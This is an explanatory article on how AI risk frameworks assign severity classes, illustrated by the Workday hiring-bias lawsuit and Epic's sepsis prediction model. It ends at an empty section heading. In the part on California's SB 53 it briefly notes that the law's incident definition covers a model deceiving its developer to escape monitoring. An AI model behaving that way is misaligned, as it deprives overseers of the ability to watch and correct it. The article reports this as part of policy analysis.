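# How AI risk frameworks rate the severity of the same failures

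## What a severity class is and who assigns one

A severity class is a label that ranks an AI system, a model, a software flaw or an event by how bad its effects are or could be. Legislatures, regulators, standards bodies, AI companies and public databases all assign severity classes, and they often rate the same failure differently. A single death linked to a chatbot can count as a "serious incident" under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, because the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page includes the death of a person. The same death would normally fall below the threshold in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, gives the general threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over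 $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

A severity scheme is any set of rules that produces such labels, and its severity floor is the least harm it counts. Two schemes can disagree without either being stricter overall, because one may rate damage alone while the other also considers its probability, or one may label a product while the other labels an event.

### Harm, hazard, severity, likelihood and risk

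Harm is damage to people, property, rights, institutions or the environment. A hazard is a source of possible harm that has not yet caused any. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments before drafting definitions of AI incidents and hazards. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sorts harms into four groups: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

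The categories cover more than their names suggest. Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under health, hate speech and disinformation under rights, and a company's loss of money or reputation under property. Damage to an election falls under infrastructure in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and under harm to communities elsewhere.

Severity is how bad a harm is, or would be if it happened. Likelihood is how probable the harm is. Risk combines the two, and the main official definitions agree on this. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes risk in its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences.

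A scheme that sorts failures by severity can rank them differently from one that sorts by risk. In a hypothetical case, a fault in a warehouse robot has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing one worker, and a fault in a chemical plant's control software has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 people. The plant's fault is a hundred times as severe. But if risk is measured as deaths multiplied by probability, the robot's fault carries ten times the risk, with 0.1 expected deaths a year compared with 0.01 for the plant's.

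Neither the AI Act's definition of risk nor NIST's requires multiplying likelihood by severity, which is only one way to combine them. Multiplication also needs real numbers, but many schemes use an ordinal scale, which ranks levels such as low, medium and high without giving the distances between them. A class can also have "risk" in its name without anyone having calculated a risk. Systems in the AI Act's second-strictest class are called high-risk mainly because of what people use them for, and no one has to measure how often they fail to apply that label.

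### Five things that a scheme can classify

The schemes that apply to AI attach their labels to five different kinds of object:

- A use. The AI Act's best-known classes depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruiters as high-risk, along with tools that score exams or decide who can get a loan. A spam filter in the same recruiter's office is not on the list, even if it runs on the same underlying model.
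- A product. Medical device regulators class the whole device, including any software that counts as a device in its own right. The class depends heavily on the intended purpose, which is the use that the maker states for the product.
- A model's capability. Companies that train the most powerful general models test whether a model could, for instance, give expert help with a biological weapon. They rate the ability itself, whether or not any user has ever asked for such help.
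- A software flaw. Security scores rate a weakness that an attacker could exploit, by how easy the attack is and how much damage it could do.
- An event that has happened. Reporting laws and incident databases start from an occurrence, such as an injury, an outage or a theft, and sort it by its consequences.

These ratings are largely independent of one another. Suppose an attacker exploits a bug in software that plans radiotherapy, and a patient receives the wrong dose. A device regulator will have classed the software years earlier, a security team will score the bug, and an incident database may record the injury. The bug can be severe even if the device is in a low class, and a bug scored as minor can still lead to a death. Similarly, EU law can treat a CV sorter as high-risk even if the model it uses is below every capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's policy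 requires stronger safeguards.

One law can also classify several of these objects. The AI Act sorts systems by use, treats AI safety components of products such as surgical robots as high-risk, singles out general-purpose models whose unusually strong capabilities create "systemic risk", and defines a serious incident as a type of event. To understand a claim that the Act rates something as serious, readers need to know which of these classifications applies.

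### Rating before harm and after it

Raters assign some severity ratings before anything has gone wrong. They must judge what could happen, and either estimate how probable it is or leave probability out. After harm has occurred, likelihood is no longer part of the rating. The remaining difficulties are establishing from the evidence how much damage there was, whether the AI system contributed to it, and how many events to count.

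Perset and Aranda base the OECD's terms on this division. They define three levels of actual harm, rising from an AI incident to a serious AI incident to an AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. They define two levels of potential harm, an AI hazard and a serious AI hazard. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. The two scales mostly list the same harms and differ in whether the harm has occurred.

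Definitions differ on how to classify near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda count them as hazards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which compares the competing definitions, notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, counts them as incidents. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is based mainly on harm that has occurred and excludes near misses.

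California's law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and most of its definition of that term covers only death, injury or damage on a large scale. But the definition also includes a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The law can therefore require a report of an event that the EU's definition of a serious incident would miss, although its general threshold is far higher than the EU's.

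How incidents are counted matters most for ratings made after the fact. Perset and Aranda define an incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" so that many small harms can add up to a serious one. According to Sidhu and colleagues, existing definitions do not settle whether the same failure, caused by one model in many separate deployments, is one incident or many. In any scheme with a numerical minimum, the answer can determine whether the harm qualifies for a rating.

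### What a class sets off

A severity class matters because of the duties attached to it. Depending on the scheme, a high rating can require an outside check before sale, stronger safeguards, a report to an authority or a repair by a set date. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha describes the AI Act as product safety law in which greater risk brings stricter requirements (Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). The Act bans practices at the top of its scale. Eight of them, including social scoring, have been unlawful since February 2025, and a ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026.

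Reporting deadlines can also rank incidents within a severity class. The AI Act requires these deadlines to take account of an incident's severity, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Sidhu and colleagues give the limits as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. A power failure that causes such a disruption must therefore be reported sooner than a death, although both are classed as serious incidents. The shorter deadline may reflect how much an authority has to do in the first hours of a blackout, rather than a judgment by lawmakers that the harm is worse.

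The same severity class can also carry different duties under different laws. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a law that the Illinois governor signed in July 2026 adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident in California and will have 72 hours in Illinois. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

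Sometimes classifying an incident as serious does not trigger a duty to report it. The European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance on serious incidents that the reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems. If a system that is not high-risk leads to a death, the death can meet the definition of a serious incident, but the system's maker does not have to report it under Article 73. If a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a separate article requires its maker to send such reports to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI.

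### The main schemes and who applies them

The table gives the schemes in outline. The AI Act takes up three rows because it classifies different objects under different provisions.

| Scheme | Who issues it | What it classifies | Levels | What a high rating triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: system classes | European Union | Uses of AI, and AI safety components of products | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal or no risk | A ban at the top; below it, strict requirements and a conformity assessment, which an outside body carries out in some cases |
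| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | European Union | A model's capability and reach | With or without systemic risk | Extra duties, including incident reports to the AI Office |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | European Union | An event | Serious or not | A report to the authorities, if the system or model is one that the duty covers |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US federal agency | Any AI risk that an organisation identifies | None fixed | Earlier and closer attention; a halt to work if the risk is unacceptable |
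| Frontier developers' policies | Each developer | A model's capability | Thresholds that the developer chooses, often in tiers | Stronger safeguards |
| State frontier AI laws | California, New York, Illinois | An event involving a frontier model | Critical safety incident or not | A report to a state agency |
| Medical device classes | National and EU law; in the US, the Food and Drug Administration applies them | A product | Classes I, II and III in the US | Closer review before sale |
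| Common Vulnerability Scoring System | FIRST, an association of security teams | A software flaw | A score from 0 to 10, grouped into bands up to "critical" | Faster repair, where a policy or contract ties deadlines to scores |
| Incident databases | The OECD, non-profit groups and universities | Reported events, sometimes including near misses | Several sets of categories, with no common scale | No legal duty; a public record |

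The three state laws almost form a single scheme. They apply to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models that a developer trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's law, the RAISE Act, uses the same floor of more than 50 people or $1 billion, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the Illinois law. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the aim of the original California law as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. Seen that way, its high floor reflects a choice about which information the state most needs, more than a judgment that smaller harms do not matter.

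Often one body issues a scheme and another applies it. Under the AI Act, a system's class depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. SB 53 gives developers more control. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they define and assess their capability thresholds, and how they apply safeguards based on the results, but they choose the thresholds themselves. Such policies were already common among the major developers before the law required them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that this arrangement is justified because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, provided that public bodies can check their claims.

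NIST leaves still more to the user. Its framework, which the agency is now revising, can help an organisation prioritise its risks, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or sector guideline sets a limit, the organisation sets its own, so two hospitals could both follow the framework and rank the same fault differently.

In incident databases, an editor or researcher assigns the label based on public reports. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. Sidhu and colleagues see some value in this variety, since people use taxonomies of causes and taxonomies of harms to answer different questions. They are more concerned about conflicting legal definitions, because those determine what a company has to do.

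## A hiring tool accused of rejecting older applicants

*Mobley v. Workday* is a lawsuit in the federal court in San Francisco over software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, and other applicants have since joined him. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, so the failure is still only alleged. If the allegation is true, the software physically injured nobody but may have unfairly denied a very large number of people a chance at a job. Severity schemes differ widely in how they rate this kind of harm.

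### What the applicants allege

Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening features, and been rejected every time. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign of automated screening. They allege discrimination by age, race, sex and disability. Their case rests on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if no harm was intended. Judge Rita Lin rejected claims that Workday meant to discriminate.

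The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match. It extracts the skills from a job posting and an applicant's CV, then tells the employer whether the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn the feature off.

Such a tool could disadvantage older people without reading a date of birth. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' current staff, so that the software may learn to favour applicants who resemble them. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs also point to proxies, facts that correlate with a protected trait. For example, a gap in employment history can indicate an illness, and Mobley's CV names Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

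Workday denies wrongdoing. It told the trade publication HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". This does not fully answer a disparate impact claim, since a tool can produce unequal results through proxies alone. Workday's other main argument is that employers configure the software and decide whom to reject. It has also told the court that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out, but Lin found this contrary to the company's account of Candidate Skills Match and to its website, which advertised "job recommendations".

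### What the court has ruled

In July 2024 Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. As Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, Lin distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly take part by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

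In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim as a collective, which people must choose to join. At that stage the plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations, not proof. Lin also held that applicants can seek an order to stop the practice without showing that they were qualified or would have got the job, because the injury is the loss of an equal chance to compete. Applicants who claim money may have to show more.

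In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact, which allowed the age claim to proceed. HR Dive reported that in the same ruling she dismissed certain claims under California law and one applicant's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend them. In June she allowed the amended California claims and a claim about proxies for disability to proceed, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Neither ruling, both of which concern which claims the plaintiffs may bring, decided whether the software disadvantaged anyone.

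The evidence on that question is thin. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data and held that Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match are legally privileged. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes filings of November 10, 2026, in which Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery does not include it. Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This makes the rejections weak evidence on their own, but it does not show that the two groups rejected older applicants at the same rate.

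### How many people it could affect

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period at issue, which began in September 2020. This is the largest figure in the case. Workday was arguing that the collective was too big to notify, and estimated that there were hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs. Lin called this a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who can join. The 1.1 billion figure counts applications, not people, and is not limited to older applicants or to employers that had switched on the AI.

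To belong to the collective, a person must be 40 or over and have applied through Workday's platform. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the application automatically. More than 15,000 people have joined. Workday has asked Lin to break up the collective, arguing that "there is no evidence" that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of them.

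The plaintiffs want Lin to certify nationwide classes for all four kinds of discrimination. They cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. For now, the number of people harmed could be anywhere from none to many millions.

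### The tool's class under the EU AI Act

The lawsuit is based on US law, but the AI Act could apply to the same software in Europe. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that a US company's recruitment tool may fall under the Act when it assesses candidates based in the EU.

The top of the Act's four tiers for systems does not apply here, because none of the bans covers matching CVs to vacancies. The tool could still be high-risk, which is the next tier down. The two tiers below that impose only transparency duties or almost no duties. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because its use appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas.

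One of those areas is employment. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, the list includes systems used to recruit or select people, in particular to place targeted job adverts, filter applications and evaluate candidates. Candidate Skills Match compares applicants' skills with the requirements of a job, so it is on the list.

A listed system can still avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it does not materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discusses four conditions, any one of which is normally enough. Candidate Skills Match would probably fail all of them:

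- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files. The draft excludes systems that score or rank the material, as this tool does.
- The system improves the result of a completed human activity, for instance by making a finished text clearer. Candidate Skills Match normally rates applicants before a recruiter has reached a decision.
- The system detects departures from past patterns of decision-making, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. This tool assesses applicants, not recruiters' past decisions.
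- The system does preparatory work, such as indexing documents. A specific evaluation of an individual case is more than preparation, according to the draft.

Even a system that meets one of these conditions loses the exemption if it profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The draft's examples include predicting someone's ability to perform a task. Rating how well a person's skills suit a job closely fits that definition, so the tool would be high-risk even if its output had little effect on the final decision.

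In the European Commission's reading, having recruiters make the decisions, as Workday says they do, would not by itself lower the system's risk class, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. The Act instead requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk. The disputed features might also count as one system even if, as Workday says, two different companies built them, because the draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

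The provider makes this assessment itself, which leaves some room for misuse. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026), a provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

### Why the error rate does not change the tier

The tier depends on how a tool is used, so two tools with very different error rates can be in the same tier. Suppose one CV-screening tool treats equally qualified older and younger applicants alike, while another wrongly rates a third of the older ones "low". Both are high-risk because employers use them to select applicants. According to the draft, there is no separate assessment of whether a listed system poses a significant risk, beyond the conditions for an exemption.

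Under the draft, a tool that rates individuals' creditworthiness is generally high-risk, but one that rates companies' creditworthiness is not if it uses only business data. The company tool would stay out of the high-risk tier even though an error of the same size could put a small company out of business.

This approach is practical because a provider must classify its system before selling it, when there may be no record of harm. Even after years of litigation, as in the Workday case, a tool's effects can be hard to establish. But the tier gives little information about whether a particular tool is dangerous. Accuracy matters only after classification, when high-risk systems have to meet requirements on performance and risk management. If a tool discriminates unlawfully, the harm may also be a serious incident, which the Act defines separately.

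### Article 7(2) and the severity of a use

The Act's fullest account of severity is in Article 7(2), which lists eleven factors for the Commission to consider when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to that of the uses already listed. Lawmakers, not the Commission, put recruitment on the list, but the eleven factors help explain why it might belong there.

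| Factor in Article 7(2) | How it could apply to CV screening |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Helping to select people for jobs |
| Extent of use | Potentially hundreds of millions of applications a year |
| Nature and amount of data | CVs are personal data and can indirectly reveal age, ethnicity or illness |
| Autonomy, and whether people can override the system | A recruiter can ignore a low rating, but may never open the CV |
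| Harm so far, or significant concerns about it | Documented allegations can count, even without a court's finding |
| Intensity of the harm, and whether it affects many people or one group disproportionately | Each rejection may cost one opportunity, but the same tool can affect many older applicants |
| Dependence on the outcome | Applicants usually cannot choose another screening method |
| Imbalance of power, or vulnerability | An employer has more information and power than an applicant |
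| How easily people can correct or reverse the outcome | Harm to fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible |
| Benefits | Employers can process applications faster |
| Protection and redress in existing EU law | EU law already prohibits age discrimination in employment |

Besides the severity of the harm, the list includes evidence about its likelihood, as well as benefits and existing legal remedies, which can count against adding a use. The Act does not weight these factors, so the Commission must decide, for instance, how a small harm to millions of people compares with a grave harm to a few.

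The rule on reversibility in Article 7(2) makes a large difference in this case. A wrongful rejection that harms a fundamental right, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, does not count as easy to correct, even if the employer could in principle reconsider the application. But the Commission applies these factors to whole categories of use, so they do not produce a score for Candidate Skills Match or any other product.

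### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties for uses in Annex III do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on August 2, 2028. The amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Some existing tools may be exempt from the duties for longer. The Act generally covers high-risk systems on the market before a cut-off date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. The Commission's draft guidelines gave that date as August 2, 2026, but they predate the amendment. Public authorities that use older systems have a separate deadline in 2030.

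The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, and consulted on it until July 23. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Details of the analysis above could therefore change, but the Act itself lists recruitment and contains the rule on profiling.

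### The same tool under NIST's framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no equivalent label, so an employer that wants a rating needs another method. An organisation that follows the framework documents the likelihood and size of each possible impact, evaluates fairness and bias, and decides which risks to treat first.

One option is NIST's Special Publication 800-30, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). NIST wrote it for information security, but it also covers errors and accidents. An assessor estimates how often an error will occur and how likely it is to cause harm, then uses a table to combine the two into an overall likelihood. A second table combines that likelihood with the impact to give a risk level. Both tables use five levels, from very low to very high.

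Two hypothetical employers use the same CV-screening tool, which wrongly gives a low rating to a suitable older applicant once in every 1,000 applications. A large retailer receives 200,000 applications a year, and its recruiters rarely open those with low ratings. An engineering firm receives 300 a year, and its recruiters read them all. Both employers rate the impact of an unlawful rejection as high.

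| Step | Retailer | Engineering firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 200 a year | About one every three years |
| Likelihood that an error occurs | Very high | Low |
| Likelihood that an error causes harm | High | Low |
| Overall likelihood | Very high | Low |
| Impact | High | High |
| Risk | High | Low |

The guide's frequency scale explains much of the difference. An error is "very likely" if it occurs more than 100 times a year and "unlikely" if it occurs less than once a year but more than once a decade. The tool is equally accurate at both companies, but each employer rates its own exposure, and a larger employer will have more errors even if the risk to each applicant is the same.

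The rating also depends on how the retailer judges impact. The guide defines a moderate impact as a "serious" adverse effect and a high one as "severe or catastrophic". If the retailer considered a lost interview serious but not severe, its risk would fall from high to moderate. Two identical retailers could therefore follow the guide correctly and reach different ratings. Even if both rated the risk as moderate, they could disagree about whether it was acceptable. Under the AI Act, by contrast, all these employers would be using a high-risk system.

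NIST is revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The 2023 version lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, and includes the point that bias can arise without intent to discriminate. Changing those passages could affect how directly the framework addresses a case like Mobley's, but employers would still have to comply with discrimination law.

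### "High-impact AI" in US agencies

The US government does have a "high-impact" category for its own uses of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, puts AI in that category when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on access to employment. A federal agency that refused interviews mainly because of a screening score would probably be using high-impact AI. Unless it obtained a waiver, the agency would have to test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and give affected people a way to appeal.

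Like the AI Act, the memorandum classifies a use without requiring proof that the tool makes errors, but its classification depends more on how the output is used. An agency whose recruiters treated the score as one minor consideration could conclude that it was not a principal basis for their decisions. The same tool would still be high-risk in the EU because it profiles applicants. The memorandum does not apply to private employers, which are the customers at issue in *Mobley*.

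Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that an April 2025 executive order directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop basing civil rights enforcement on disparate impact, the theory behind Mobley's private lawsuit. The order has not ended the lawsuit.

### Schemes that give this failure no class

Discrimination law can make a company liable, but it does not place the tool in a severity class. Plaintiffs in a disparate impact case have to show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that it caused the disparity.

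Several of the AI and software schemes do not cover this failure. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, but a hiring tool can produce biased ratings without an attacker. Medical device classes do not apply to recruitment software. Frontier developers' policies concern the dangerous capabilities of their most powerful models, so they would not classify a CV-matching tool. Incident databases could record the allegations but have no common scale for rating them.

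California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois would exclude the case even if Workday's tools ran on a frontier model. Their general threshold counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so lost interviews would not count toward it even if the plaintiffs proved that the software had unfairly rejected millions of people.

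## Hospital software that misses sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It causes roughly 270,000 deaths a year in the US, according to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*. Treatment works best when it starts early, so many hospitals run software that scans patients' records and warns staff when sepsis looks likely. If the software misses a case and staff assume that no warning means no sepsis, treatment may come too late.

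Unlike a biased hiring tool, hospital software that misses sepsis can cause physical harm, including death. Medical device law is meant to address such dangers, but some of the most widely used sepsis software in the US had no device class when hospitals began using it.

### The Epic model and the 2021 validation

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model, a statistical formula that uses data from a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, though Epic had not put it through review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

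The best-known independent test appeared in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Andrew Wong and colleagues reviewed the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%. The researchers checked whether the model's score had reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range, before the sepsis began.

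The model flagged 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was 33%. It produced alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Staff who checked each flagged patient once would have examined about eight people for every sepsis case. Rechecking patients at every alert to find sepsis in the next four hours would have raised that number to 109, a figure that the review *Transforming sepsis management* also gives.

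Wong's team measured overall accuracy with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's team found 0.63 at Michigan.

The study measured the model's accuracy and did not count injuries. A missed case did not necessarily mean late treatment, because doctors recognise much sepsis without an alert. Of the patients the model correctly flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Part of the difficulty is the disease itself. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not".

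### Later evaluations and a second version

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. Its AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

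The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) describes an evaluation on 77,000 hospitalised adults that found this problem. The model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when an alert was of little use.

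Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single formula, and Epic lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and ran both versions on the same patients. The new version did better at every site:

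| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The correct alerts from version 2 came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site. The alert burden was still high, with 24 to 69 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within four hours.

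The researchers chose the 60% detection rate to compare sites, and a hospital could set a lower threshold to catch more cases, with more false alarms. The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all cases there.

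Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

### A similar product that went through FDA review

On April 2, 2024, the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis. MedTech Dive reported that it was the first AI tool for predicting and diagnosing sepsis to get FDA authorisation. The tool also turns a patient's record into a risk score, but its maker intends it for a narrower group of patients.

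| | Epic Sepsis Model, version 2 | Sepsis ImmunoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults in the emergency department or admitted to hospital | Patients with suspected sepsis for whom a doctor has ordered a blood culture |
| Output | A score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, with alerts above a chosen threshold | A risk score and one of four risk categories |
| Period covered | The hospital stay | The 24 hours after assessment |
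| Validation | 227,091 encounters at four health systems | 746 patients at three hospitals |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.81 |

The ImmunoScore validation figures come from Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces FDA data. Epic's model scores every patient, including many who are plainly not septic and are easy to tell apart from the very ill. ImmunoScore has the harder task of separating patients who all looked ill enough for a doctor to suspect sepsis, so the figures do not show that Epic's model is more accurate.

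Because of its narrower purpose, ImmunoScore also cannot find septic patients whom nobody suspects, and finding them is the main reason for running an alert across a whole hospital. A tool from Bayesian Health that more closely matches Epic's model received clearance on April 30, 2026. It monitors patients continuously and does not need a doctor to suspect sepsis first, according to Healthcare Dive. The company's founder told MedCity News (2026) that its years of work with the FDA had included evaluating the risks of missed cases and alert fatigue.

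### When decision support is not a device

Before the FDA can give software a class, the software has to count as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. Software must meet all four of these criteria to escape the device rules:

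1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. A sepsis tool that reads single test results and occasional vital signs can pass, although the FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or with other medical information, such as clinical guidelines. A sepsis tool that reads health records passes.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without issuing a specific diagnosis or directive. A sepsis alarm fails, because it tells staff that one particular patient may have a life-threatening condition.
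4. It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendation independently. The alarm fails here too, since staff are unlikely to have time for such a review in an emergency.

The FDA's guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. Part of the agency's reasoning is that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when short of time. They may follow bad advice, or they may fail to act because no alert prompted them, which can delay treatment.

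None of the four criteria sets a minimum accuracy. For the fourth, the FDA recommends that makers describe their validation results so that doctors can judge the software's limits, but a sepsis alarm with excellent results would still be a device. Congress did let the government bring excluded software back under the device rules if it finds, after public comment, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

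The FDA's position on sepsis alerts dates back to at least 2022, when its guidance made clear that software giving a risk score should be regulated as a device, according to MedTech Dive. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics objected that the guidance imposed conditions not in the statute.

The FDA relaxed its guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a slightly corrected version on January 29. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules when software offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The change can cover a tool that predicts a patient's future heart problems from facts such as weight and smoking history, but the same tool remains under FDA oversight if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. Sepsis alerts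 are just as urgent, so the change does not cover them either.

FDA guidance does not bind the agency or companies, and hospitals kept using unreviewed sepsis tools after 2022. The Epic model's lack of an FDA device class is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous it is. Under the FDA's current interpretation, the model's alerts perform a device function.

### The FDA's three device classes

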